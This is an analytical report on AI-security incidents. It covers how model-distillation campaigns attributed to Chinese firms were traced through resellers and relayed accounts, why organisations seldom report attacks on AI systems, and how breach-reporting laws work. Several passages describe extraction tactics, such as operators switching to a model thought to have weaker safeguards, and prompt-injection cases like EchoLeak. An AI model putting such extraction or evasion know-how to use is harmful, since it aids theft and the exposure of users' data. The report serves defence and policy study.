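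When customers use a model through a reseller, the provider can see the reseller's accounts but not the customers behind them. One customer's requests may pass through hundreds of accounts, and one account may carry requests from many customers. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second pool. Some of the accounts were also carrying requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. An investigator who attributed every request in those accounts to Alibaba would have blamed it for its competitors' traffic. Anthropic doesn't explain how it separated the companies' requests.

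Resellers also use stolen API keys, which lead only to the victim. A provider that cancels one may interrupt the victim's own service.

When a company relays its customers' requests, even the content of those requests can mislead investigators. One user of Moonshot's Kimi model, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu and asked whether a person was behaving abnormally. Moonshot forwarded the request to Claude. DeepSeek relayed requests that contained working credentials for a Russian government database. Someone who read these requests without knowing about the relays could have concluded that the Chinese military and a Russian agency were using Claude on purpose.

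According to Anthropic, Xiaomi instead saved its own users' conversations and replayed them through Claude to produce training data, but did not send Claude's answers to those users. The names and email addresses in the requests belonged to people who had chosen a Xiaomi model.

A company that buys transcripts needs no accounts. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought conversations that intermediaries had logged while ordinary people used Claude. The original traffic could not have led to SenseTime, because the people asking the questions had no connection with it. Anthropic may have learned of the purchases because SenseTime also used Claude to write its distillation software and monitor training. Buyers may also get transcripts from a weaker model than the one advertised. When researchers at the German institute CISPA tested a model that a proxy sold as Gemini 2.5, it scored 37 per cent on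 a set of medical questions, compared with 84 per cent for the model Google sells.

Anthropic also accuses MiniMax of running its own reseller through a shell company. The service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, which Anthropic takes as a sign that MiniMax set it up to collect the models' answers. That is plausible, but a reseller could also leave out Chinese models because its customers can easily get them elsewhere. Anthropic says the shell company has no obvious links to MiniMax, but Anthropic doesn't explain how it found the connection.

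### The September accusations

In its September report, Anthropic attributes campaigns to seven companies, including the three it had named in February. Shortly before that report, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026).

| Company | Anthropic, February | Anthropic, September | US agencies |
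|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 exchanges | 12.1 million in 14 days | Named |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July | Named |
| MiniMax | 13 million | Reseller, no count | Named |
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million, May to July | Named |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | 3.4 million in 17 days | Named |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000 in 20 days | Not named |
| SenseTime | Not named | Bought transcripts, no count | Not named |
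| StepFun | Not named | Not named | Named |

The September report gives more detail about what the operators did with Claude. Alibaba's operators used it to help build systems for training models. Zhipu's operators ran 770,609 exchanges in ten days through a program that cleaned up captured reasoning, and later switched from Claude Fable to Opus 4.6 because they thought Opus's safeguards were weaker. Conversations like these are better evidence than a sudden rise in traffic because they can reveal an operator's purpose and sometimes its identity, as programmers often paste in internal code. But Anthropic published no identifying extracts, although the same report lists the domains and a network address used in a dating-app fraud.

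The account numbers are hard to reconcile. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* covers a letter Anthropic sent to two US senators in June. In the letter, Anthropic attributes 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, made through almost 25,000 accounts, to operators affiliated with Alibaba. The September report mentions more than 3,500 accounts at the campaign's peak and nearly 5,000 in the first pool. The figures may all be correct, since they cover different periods, but any count also depends on which shared accounts Anthropic included.

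Anthropic does not attach a probability to "high confidence". If the phrase meant 95 per cent, and the seven attributions were independent, there would be a 30 per cent chance that at least one was wrong.

For each company, the agencies list American models it allegedly distilled and the skills it wanted. They don't explain how they know, or how much of their information came from providers such as Anthropic. If most of it did, the advisory is not independent confirmation.

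The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, which can't be right as written. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and the advisory dates R1 to early 2025. DeepSeek may have used the newer models for later versions of V3, but then the agencies' dates are wrong. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download, so Moonshot didn't need a fraudulent account to use it. These problems are a reason to be careful with details that nobody outside can check, though they don't clear either company.

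The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that White House official Michael Kratsios made a similar accusation in July. But according to Anthropic's September report, only one of its distillation cases involved Fable, and that was an attempt by Zhipu. The agencies may have other evidence that isn't in Anthropic's report.

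### Whether the Chinese government knew

The agencies say the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", but don't explain why they think so. This is a weaker claim than saying Beijing ordered the campaigns. Chinese officials have certainly known about the allegations, since OpenAI said publicly in January 2025 that DeepSeek may have used its data, and US officials raised the subject with Chinese regulators in July 2026. But they could have known about the allegations without knowing about the campaigns while they were under way.

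NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company records and government documents. The government documents encourage distillation to bring cheaper AI into factories, but contain no instruction for companies to distil American models. According to one person familiar with the discussions, Chinese developers recently asked their industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection. They would have had little need to ask if they were acting on government orders.

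The relays are also evidence against close state direction, because a government managing Moonshot's campaign would hardly have wanted footage from cameras outside military facilities to reach an American company. A government may still have known about or approved of other parts of the campaign.

In espionage cases, the choice of victims can help identify a state. Anthropic linked one Russian-speaking operator to state espionage partly because the targets included Ukrainian ministries, embassies and makers of military drones. The choice of target doesn't help in the same way in extraction cases, because an AI company has an obvious commercial reason to copy a better model.

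### Replies and objections

The named companies have said very little. *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic* (Babu) reports that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond to Reuters in February. NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says* reports that Moonshot declined to comment on the September report and that DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond outside business hours. Their silence is not evidence of guilt, because a company facing possible sanctions has reason to say nothing even if the accusation is false.

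China's Ministry of Commerce answered for the accused companies. In July, it said the accusations lacked "any actual evidence" (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, 2026). National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* includes a translation of the ministry's September reply, which calls distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, including American ones. The ministry accuses Washington of double standards, protecting a monopoly, and using security agencies to serve private companies. It doesn't discuss the fraudulent accounts or any company's alleged campaign.

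The complaint about missing evidence concerns attribution, and it is fair based on the public record. The accusers describe evidence that would be strong if accurate, but outsiders cannot examine it.

The ministry also argues that Chinese models appeared too soon after the American ones for distillation to explain them. This could count against a specific claim, such as the one about Fable 5 and Kimi K3, if the interval was too short for training. It is less persuasive against extraction in general, because developers can add distilled data late in training, and the operators that Anthropic identified as MiniMax's began using a new Claude model within a day.

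The argument that distillation is normal concerns only whether the conduct was wrong. It makes the accusations somewhat more believable, because it suggests that the companies had the skills and saw nothing improper in the practice. The Reuters review found an April 2025 paper in which Alibaba researchers described training smaller Qwen models on material generated with OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Because the researchers published it themselves, the paper is better public evidence than anything Anthropic released. But it shows only that Alibaba's staff used one American company's models in their research, not that they ran fraudulent accounts at another. The Georgetown University CSET translators of the July reply say that the ministry denies distillation while arguing that it is widespread. Both positions can hold if the ministry means that the practice is common but these companies did not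 do what Washington alleges.

Critics have several reasons to question Anthropic's motives. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, recalls that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims that it had downloaded pirated books for training. Music publishers are suing it over song lyrics. Anthropic used its February post to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China, and its June letter to ask Congress to penalise the laboratories responsible. It is also preparing to sell shares to the public, and cheaper Chinese models could reduce its sales.

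These interests give Anthropic a motive to publicise Chinese cases and to word its conclusions strongly. They are a reason to want outside checks, but they don't show that someone else ran the accounts. Anthropic's copyright record affects how much sympathy it deserves, but has no bearing on attribution. The critics have interests too. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, who called the Alibaba accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later.

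Distillation can also be acceptable even when the methods used to obtain the data are not. The ministry calls American companies' regional restrictions unfair, and someone who agrees may see little wrong with getting around them. That would not excuse using stolen cards or sending customers' private data to another company without telling them. According to a US official, Chinese regulators said in July that they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

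How much distillation explains China's progress is disputed. The US agencies call it the core of the companies' strategy, while two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Correctly attributing an attack would not resolve this dispute, because a company can collect millions of answers and still make most of its progress through other work.

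### The cost of a wrong attribution

Mistakes do more harm as the claim gets broader. A provider that wrongly links an account may cut off a paying customer. If it names the wrong company, it can damage that company's sales and expose it to sanctions, and the company has no obvious forum in which to contest unpublished evidence. A lawsuit would let the company challenge the evidence, but Anthropic had not announced one when Lichtenberg wrote in February. A wrong accusation against a government can start a trade dispute, and China's Ministry of Commerce has already threatened countermeasures.

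The harm to innocent customers also depends on how a company responds to a suspected attack. The US agencies advise AI companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect extraction, so that stolen answers are less useful for training. Google Threat Intelligence Group says Google has defences that can make a copied model perform worse, but doesn't say whether these defences change the answers customers receive.

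Secretly giving a suspected operator slightly worse answers may waste weeks of its work, whereas an operator that loses its account knows at once and opens another. But a wrongly suspected customer also gets worse answers, pays full price for them, and doesn't know there is a decision to appeal. If the customer is a hospital or a software company, the errors may reach patients or users.

In a hypothetical example, a provider has a million accounts, of which 5,000 belong to extraction campaigns. A detector that catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of legitimate accounts would flag 4,500 hostile accounts and 4,975 legitimate ones. If the provider altered its answers to every flagged account, more than half of the affected customers would have done nothing wrong.

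If a provider wrongly attributes an attack to a customer and responds by giving that customer subtly worse answers, it might never discover the mistake. Wrongly banned customers complain, which helps the provider estimate its false positive rate. Customers who receive subtly worse answers will probably blame the model or suspect that an attacker has tampered with their system. They could compare their answers with those from another account, but few would think to do so.

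Sophisticated operators are more likely to notice altered answers. According to the advisory, the Chinese companies have systems that check the quality of answers to detect countermeasures. A small business usually has no such system, so altered answers may deceive innocent customers for longer than they deceive the intended target.

When an account relays answers to other people, silently degrading those answers also harms the people who receive them. If Anthropic had silently degraded the answers it sent to Moonshot's accounts, Moonshot would have passed some of them on to people who thought they were using Kimi.

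Providers have less harmful options. Anthropic now has Claude summarise its reasoning before it answers, which makes the transcripts less useful for training. Anthropic can also require the user of a suspicious account to verify their identity, and it bans accounts whose users fail. Identity brokers can help an attacker pass the check, and an honest user may resent it or lack the right documents. But the customer at least knows the provider suspects them and has a chance to respond.

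## Why organisations do not report

Many organisations never report attacks, whether or not they know who was responsible. Some don't notice the attack. Others mistake it for an ordinary fault, find nowhere suitable to report it, or decide to keep quiet. These reasons call for different remedies. Fines for failing to report can't make a company report an attack it never noticed, and better detection achieves little if the company's lawyers advise against telling anyone.

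### Attacks that nobody noticed

For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations, most of them in security-sensitive fields such as banking, healthcare and government. Of the 25 that gave a clear answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Only five of the 28 had a working knowledge of attacks on such systems, and security analysts could see almost nothing of what happened inside them. Some organisations assumed that the model's supplier would handle security.

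Participants in the workshop that Musser and colleagues describe reached a similar view two years later, and added that a company may have little incentive to acquire the skills it lacks. A company that would get only bad publicity from finding an attack has a reason not to look for one.

Newer surveys suggest that many organisations still can't tell whether anyone has breached their AI systems. HiddenLayer (2026), which sells security for AI models, surveyed 250 IT and security leaders and found that 31 per cent didn't know whether their organisation had suffered an AI security breach in the past year. In a study by IBM (2025), however, only 8 per cent of organisations didn't know whether anyone had breached their AI models or applications.

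ISACA, a professional association that sells training and credentials, polled 681 European professionals in IT audit, security and related fields in February 2026. It reports that 35 per cent of organisations could not say whether an AI-powered cyberattack had hit them. The question was about attacks made with AI, such as convincing phishing emails, so this is only indirect evidence about attacks on AI systems. A team that misses AI-powered attacks may well also miss attacks on its AI systems, but ISACA didn't test this.

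Automatic monitoring misses some incidents too. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. The analysis covered incidents of all kinds. People are probably less reliable at reporting attacks that monitors miss, because an attack may give users no reason to complain.

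The evidence may also expire. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what a report on a compromised AI agent should contain. They warn that an attacker can corrupt an agent step by step, and that European law requires certain logs to be kept for six months, which may pass before anyone recognises the result as an attack.

### Attacks taken for something else

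*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 people who worked with machine learning. Twenty-four (17.3 per cent) said someone had circumvented their AI systems. When asked what had happened, only five described an attack on machine learning. Six described data breaches that may have been unrelated to machine learning, four described ordinary security problems such as criminals using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency, and nine gave too little detail to classify.

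Even the five cases are uncertain. Two involved self-driving vehicles that misread images, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. In the clearest case, a partner company's employees, who feared losing their jobs to automation, stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data, which a manager could easily have put down to carelessness. An accident can also be mistaken for an attack. Another respondent described a case that resembled poisoning, in which one very common malware family had distorted a model's training, but the cause was a badly configured filter.

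The sample probably overstates how well people in the industry recognise attacks. Nine people looked at the questionnaire and declined because they felt they knew too little, had no experience of the subject or thought it irrelevant to their work. One more declined because of confidentiality, although the survey was anonymous.

Some AI incidents are easier to recognise than attacks. In *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), a study of critical infrastructure organisations, the incidents participants reported most often involved staff uploading sensitive material to public AI tools. Security teams already know how to recognise a leaked document, but they may have no category for an AI assistant that followed an attacker's instructions. Uploads may also be more common than attacks.

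### Nowhere suitable to report

At the 2022 workshop, several participants from industry and government said they would benefit from regular exchanges about attacks, but Musser and colleagues found no trusted forum where companies could share such information with legal protection. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, still discusses a dedicated sharing organisation as something to build, and names competition law, liability and contracts as obstacles. For example, two rival providers may worry that exchanging details about suspicious customers would break competition law, and a contract may forbid a deployer to discuss the provider's product.

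People don't always know about the reporting channels that exist. *FLARE-AI* (2026) found that many researchers who look for flaws in AI systems were unaware of OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels, or didn't know which channel applied to which flaw. OpenAI has several channels that may cover the same category of flaw. A small company whose chatbot starts behaving oddly will probably know even less than these researchers. Those who find the right channel may still achieve nothing, as happened when the Israeli researchers reported the scam phone numbers to Google and OpenAI.

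Public databases accept reports from anyone, but give the sender nothing in return. Agarwal and Nene (2025), who examined two of the main databases in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, add that people may not report incidents for fear of exposing private data. Most databases therefore depend on news articles instead of first-hand accounts, as Bieringer and colleagues found.

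Some organisations have no internal channel for reporting incidents. In a survey by Keeper Security, which sells password-management software, 22 per cent of respondents said their organisation had no system for reporting breaches to its leadership, according to Digiworld's *Survey focuses on cybersecurity disasters*. The survey covered cyber incidents in general. With AI, it is also often unclear which team is responsible. In HiddenLayer's 2026 survey, 73 per cent of respondents reported internal conflict over who owns the security controls for AI.

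### What surveys reveal about deliberate silence

Of the 250 IT leaders surveyed for HiddenLayer's 2025 report, 74 per cent said their organisation definitely knew of an AI breach in 2024, and 45 per cent said their organisation had chosen not to report a breach because of concerns about its reputation. In the company's 2026 survey, 53 per cent admitted withholding a report for fear of a backlash, although 85 per cent supported mandatory disclosure.

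These figures show that deliberate silence is common enough for many managers to admit it, but we can't calculate a rate from them. HiddenLayer doesn't say whether the 45 per cent is a share of all the organisations or only of those with a breach. If it is a share of all of them, about 61 per cent of the organisations that knew of a breach kept one quiet. HiddenLayer also doesn't say who should have received the report, which matters because failing to tell a regulator may break the law, whereas not telling a newspaper is normal.

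"Breach" is equally vague. Respondents to the 2025 report most often named malware in models downloaded from public repositories as the source. One company might count such a file as a breach as soon as a scanner finds it, and another only if it does damage. HiddenLayer's own figures are also inconsistent. Its first report, published in 2024, found that 77 per cent of 150 leaders had identified a breach in the previous year, but the 2025 report gives the earlier figure as 67 per cent.

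Other surveys used different questions and produced very different results. The research firm Gartner (2025) asked about attacks through an AI application's prompt, which presumably include failed ones. IBM's figure rose from 13 per cent in 2025 to more than 20 per cent in *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026), but the 2026 study covers only organisations that had already suffered a data breach (IBM, *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated*, 2026).

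| Survey | Sample | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | 139 practitioners | Attacks on machine learning that respondents could describe | 3.6% |
| HiddenLayer, 2025 | 250 IT leaders | Organisations "definitely knowing" of an AI breach in 2024 | 74% |
| Gartner, 2025 | 302 cybersecurity leaders | An attack through an AI application's prompt in the past 12 months | 32% |
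| IBM, 2025 | Organisations in its yearly study of data breaches | A breach of AI models or applications | 13% |
| IBM, 2026 | 602 organisations with a data breach | A breach targeting AI models or applications | More than 20% |

Surveys on cyber incidents in general have the same weakness. In Keeper's survey, 48 per cent of respondents knew of an attack that their organisation had not reported to the proper authorities. (Digiworld gives neither the survey's date nor its sample size.) The share of attacks that went unreported could be much lower. If each organisation had suffered ten attacks and left each one unreported with a probability of 6.3 per cent, about 48 per cent of organisations would have had at least one unreported attack.

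In a survey of 200 security leaders in the US, the UK and Ireland by the security firm VikingCloud, reported by Cybersecurity Dive, 48 per cent had not told their executives or board about a "material" incident in the past year. Scott Kimpel, a lawyer, objected that the survey did not define "material" and that many companies' response plans require staff to inform the board only in very limited circumstances. VikingCloud also did not ask whether the companies were publicly traded, so the results don't show how many had a legal duty to disclose.

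All these vendors sell protection against the problem they measured, which is a reason for caution, but a neutral sponsor who asked the same questions would get equally unclear answers. A usable rate needs a fixed definition, a random sample from a known group of organisations, and a list of attacks that doesn't depend on the victims' own accounts. A model provider could supply such a list. Suppose it had seen attacks on 200 of its customers, and an auditor found that 120 had noticed and 30 had told anyone. Then 80 customers (40 per cent) would have missed the attack, and 90 (45 per cent) would have noticed it but told no one. The auditor could ask those 90 why. The result would still leave out any attack that the provider had missed.

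*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 publicly known AI incidents to the filings of the companies involved with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The incidents cover AI harms of every kind, not only attacks. The companies themselves reported fewer than 2 per cent of them. Yet filings had mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67 per cent of system failures, a category that includes attacks. Meta, for instance, warned investors in its January 2026 filing that prompt injection could happen. Companies are evidently more willing to describe possible attacks than actual ones, though many incidents may have been too small to matter to investors.

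### When reporting pays

A company that has noticed an attack and knows where to report it can be expected to compare the costs. Let q be the chance that a concealed attack comes to light anyway, and F what the company would then lose through fines, lawsuits and departing customers. H is the value of any outside help that a report brings. On the other side, R is the damage a report does to the company's reputation, L is the legal exposure it creates, and C is the expected cost of copycats who learn from it. The company gains by reporting if

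q × F + H > R + L + C

A hypothetical company's chatbot leaked some customer records after a prompt injection. The company estimates a 10 per cent chance that a concealed leak would be discovered and a $2 million loss if it were, so the expected penalty for concealment is $200,000. Reporting would avoid that penalty and bring outside help worth $50,000, for a total benefit of $250,000. But it would cost $300,000 in reputation, $150,000 in legal exposure and $50,000 in copycat attacks, for a total of $500,000, so the company keeps quiet.

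| Change to the invented example | Left side | Right side | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $250,000 | $500,000 | Silence |
| Extra $1 million fine for concealment | $350,000 | $500,000 | Silence |
| Chance of discovery rises to 25% | $550,000 | $500,000 | Report |
| Outside help worth $200,000 | $400,000 | $500,000 | Silence |
| Safe harbour removes legal exposure | $250,000 | $350,000 | Silence |
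| Confidentiality cuts reputational damage to $60,000 | $250,000 | $260,000 | Silence |
| Safe harbour and confidentiality together | $250,000 | $110,000 | Report |

The extra fine of $1 million adds only $100,000 to the left side, because the company expects to escape it nine times out of ten. The fine would have to exceed $2.5 million to change the decision. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) uses a similar calculation in a formal model of AI vendors, where a vendor's added exposure depends on the scale of enforcement multiplied by the chance that an incident reaches the regulator in usable form. A reporting duty with weak follow-up therefore adds little to the vendor's exposure. In practice, a company that can hide an attack has some control over the chance that a usable report reaches the regulator.

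A safe harbour, a legal promise that nobody will use an incident report against the company that files it, matters most where lawyers control the response. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes evidence from cyber insurance that companies suppress forensic findings to avoid creating proof of their own negligence. This harms their own security as well as everyone else's. But a safe harbour for the report wouldn't necessarily stop customers from suing over the incident if they learnt of it some other way.

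Confidentiality helps more in this example because reputational damage is the largest loss. But customers whose records leaked may not find out, and other companies learn nothing unless the recipient of the report passes on an anonymous warning. Confidentiality may also fail. The experts consulted by Pustozerova and colleagues worried that reports could leak sensitive data and that attackers could target the reporting system.

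With different numbers, a safe harbour or a fine alone might be enough. Generally, though, companies have the least reason to report the attacks that outsiders are least likely to discover. Cline could hardly have hidden an unauthorised release that another firm detected within fourteen minutes. But if a prompt injection affects only a private chat, the company may be the only one that knows. This distorts public records. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) notes that the AI Incident Database favours visible and newsworthy events, while technical weaknesses may go unreported because a company quietly fixed them or the attacker was not detected.

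The same reasoning helps explain why Anthropic and Google publicised model extraction. A provider that accuses a rival of copying its model looks like a victim of theft rather than careless with customers' data, so its reputation suffers less. It may also gain a lot of help, such as the export controls and penalties that Anthropic asked for.

The person who decides whether to report an attack often has different interests from the company. In Keeper's survey, the main reasons for not telling leadership about an attack were fear of repercussions (43 per cent), a belief that a report was unnecessary (36 per cent) and forgetting (32 per cent). In VikingCloud's survey, 40 per cent cited worry about a punitive response from executives or the board. An engineer who could lose a job over an attack may hide it even if the company would gain by reporting it. Fining the company won't necessarily change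 the engineer's mind, but a promise not to punish honest reports might. Neither measure would do much about people forgetting to report.

### One company pays and others benefit

The inequality omits the benefit of a report to other companies. Suppose 199 other companies use the same chatbot software, and each would save $10,000 if it heard about the attack in time to protect itself. A report would then be worth nearly $2 million to them in total. But reporting would cost the attacked company $250,000 more than staying silent, so it does not report and the others remain exposed.

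If each of the 200 companies suffered a different attack of this kind and all reported, each would lose $250,000 once and gain up to $1.99 million from the others' warnings. But each would do even better by staying silent and reading the others' reports. Economists call this a collective action problem, and goodwill rarely solves it when cooperating is expensive. Competition makes it worse, because a company's warning may help its rivals.

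Companies can also learn more by pooling their warnings, because each may see only part of an attack. A deployer may decide that a strange email is too trivial to report, not knowing that 50 deployers received the same email as part of a campaign. Near misses, attacks that almost succeeded, could be just as informative, but Sidhu and colleagues note that AI has no widely used system for collecting them.

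*Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes that a government database accept anonymous reports and offer something in return, such as bulletins on trends and good practice. Anonymity would reduce the downsides of reporting, but if every company receives the bulletins, those that stay silent benefit as much as those that report. The reward encourages reporting only if companies that report get something extra, such as help with their own investigations or earlier access to other companies' warnings.

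*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests that reporting systems may work better when reporters share an interest in revealing the risks, or when the systems include safe harbours or other incentives. Organisations may well share an interest in revealing attacks on widely used software, since one that reports an attack this year could be a victim next year. They do not share that interest when a weakness affects only one provider's model, because its competitors have nothing comparable to offer in exchange.

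The people harmed may not be part of any such exchange. A traveller who calls a scam number from a chatbot's answer loses money, but the provider considers that loss only if it leads to a lawsuit, a fine or lost customers. A duty to report is one way to make companies take such losses into account.

### Good reasons to wait

Keeping an unrepaired weakness private sometimes protects people, because attackers can learn what to try from a public account. AI systems can take a long time to repair. Musser and colleagues note that a fix may require expensive retraining, make the model worse at its normal work, or not be possible at all. Many workshop participants who favoured transparency opposed telling the public about every vulnerability. Aim Labs and Microsoft kept EchoLeak private for almost five months, until after Microsoft had deployed a fix. An earlier announcement would have put every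 Copilot customer at risk.

Waiting for a complete fix before reporting is harder to justify when one may never come, as with prompt injection in general, because a company could then stay silent indefinitely. It makes more sense to wait until customers have a practical way to reduce the risk, such as switching off the feature that lets an assistant open outside links, and to set a date for reviewing the decision to wait.

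An active investigation can be another good reason not to report. An attacker who learns of it can delete evidence, move to another service or switch accounts, as Alibaba did after Anthropic banned its first pool. But the attack continues while the provider waits. The provider bears most of the harm from the delay if the attacker is only copying a model, but if the attacker is stealing customers' data, the harm falls on customers who never agreed to the delay.

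A report can also harm people who had nothing to do with the attack. A full record of a compromised agent may contain its memory, private messages and details of every system it could reach. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore stress that investigators' need for evidence must be weighed against privacy law and trade secrets. Early reports are also often wrong, and one that names a suspect can do lasting damage. A company can reduce both risks by limiting its first report to what it has established and leaving out names and conversations.

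Some attacks aren't worth reporting individually. A public chatbot may receive many crude injection attempts that fail, and a separate report on each would make reports of serious attacks harder to find. A monthly count of the failed attempts would be enough to show a sudden increase.

Most of these reasons justify withholding details from the public, but not keeping the attack secret from everyone. A deployer with an unrepaired weakness can tell the model provider privately, and a company can usually inform the police or a regulator during an investigation. In a legitimate delay, the organisation is also working on the problem. Cline did not act on Adnan Khan's private report for more than five weeks. After he published, it took only half an hour to remove the vulnerable workflow.

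## How earlier security reporting regimes work

Outside AI, legislators have spent more than twenty years trying to discourage companies from keeping security incidents secret. In 2002 California passed the first US law requiring companies to tell people when their personal data had been stolen, and all the other states followed. The European Union, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the US Congress later added requirements to inform regulators, investors and security agencies.

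The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) collects voluntary accounts of mistakes and near misses from pilots and other aviation workers. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure, also voluntary, gives software makers time to repair a flaw before its finder publishes it. The designers of each regime had to decide what people should report, how quickly, to whom, and what they would get in return.

### When each clock starts

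The state breach laws have the narrowest reporting trigger. A company must notify people when an unauthorised person obtains certain kinds of data about them, such as a name together with a Social Security number. Most states make an exception for encrypted data. CNA explained in September 2026 that the requirements differ by state and that no comprehensive federal law exists. Florida gives companies 30 days to notify people from when they determine, or have reason to believe, that a breach occurred, while Texas gives them 60 days from the determination.

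The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers every kind of personal data. Its Article 33, *Notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority*, requires an organisation to report a breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A later notification must explain the delay. European regulators consider an organisation aware once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data, which leaves time for a short investigation. A company that processes data for someone else must tell that customer "without undue delay", but has no fixed deadline in hours. If the risk is high, the organisation must also tell the people concerned, according to the legal guide *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)*.

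The SEC requires companies listed on US stock markets to disclose a material cybersecurity incident, meaning one that matters to investors, within four business days of deciding that it is material. Companies must make that decision without unreasonable delay, so that they can't postpone the deadline by postponing the decision. The US Attorney General can delay a filing that would endanger national security or public safety.

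Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022. The statute, published in govinfo's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, requires a covered organisation to report a substantial incident to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it occurred. The organisation must also report a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it, even if the attack was not a substantial incident. The law excludes anything a tester does in good faith at the owner's request, so an authorised test like the one on Bunq's assistant would not have to be reported.

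The EU's NIS2 directive applies to important organisations in sectors such as energy, health and digital infrastructure. Under the directive (EUR-Lex, 2022), an incident is significant if it has caused or could cause severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to others. After becoming aware of a significant incident, the organisation sends an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Within a month of that notification, it sends a final report, or a progress report if the incident is still going on.

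The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to classify each incident using measures such as the number of affected clients and the cost. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) requires a first notification within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after the firm becomes aware of it. The firm must then submit an intermediate report within 72 hours of that notification, even if nothing has changed, and a final report within a month of the latest intermediate report.

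Oddly, the DORA rule gives a firm one hour to report an incident if it classifies the incident as major 23 hours after noticing it, but four hours if classification takes 25 hours.

Suppose an American bank's European subsidiary notices strange activity in a database at 9 a.m. on a Monday. It classifies the incident as major at 3 p.m., so the DORA notification is due by 7 p.m. At 5 p.m. it establishes that someone has copied customers' records, so the GDPR notification is due by 5 p.m. on Thursday. On Thursday the parent company decides that the incident is material, so the SEC filing is due by the following Wednesday. If nobody had looked at the database, none of these reporting periods would have started. The reporting period for ransom payments is the only one in these laws that starts with the payment itself rather than with something the organisation learns or concludes.

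### Protection, penalties and replies

The previous section's inequality predicts that companies will report more if a regime reduces their legal exposure or reputational damage, or gives them useful help. The laws differ most on these points.

The GDPR enforces reporting mainly through punishment. Under Article 83 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), an organisation that breaks the notification rule risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A regulator deciding on a fine must consider whether the organisation itself came forward. This gives organisations an incentive to report but no safe harbour, because the notification can still lead the regulator to security failures that carry their own fines. Article 33 does not oblige the regulator to reply to a notification.

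Under NIS2, notifying does not in itself increase an organisation's liability. Failure to notify a significant incident counts as a serious infringement, and as a last resort authorities can ask for a temporary ban on a chief executive. The national response team or authority must reply to a notification without undue delay, if possible within 24 hours of the early warning. The reply must include initial feedback and, if the organisation asks, advice on limiting the damage.

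CIRCIA offers the broadest legal protection. According to govinfo, reports are exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and nobody can use them as evidence in court or sue a company for submitting one. Regulators cannot base enforcement on information they obtained solely through a report, unless they let companies meet their reporting rules by filing with CISA. But anyone suing over the attack itself can still obtain the company's logs and internal emails.

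If a company fails to report, CISA first sends it a request for information. The company's answer still has the same protection. If the company does not answer adequately, CISA can issue a subpoena and ask the Attorney General to enforce it in court. CISA may share what it obtains by subpoena with prosecutors or regulators. In return for reports, CISA must check immediately whether an incident is part of a continuing threat and send anonymised warnings to others who may be at risk.

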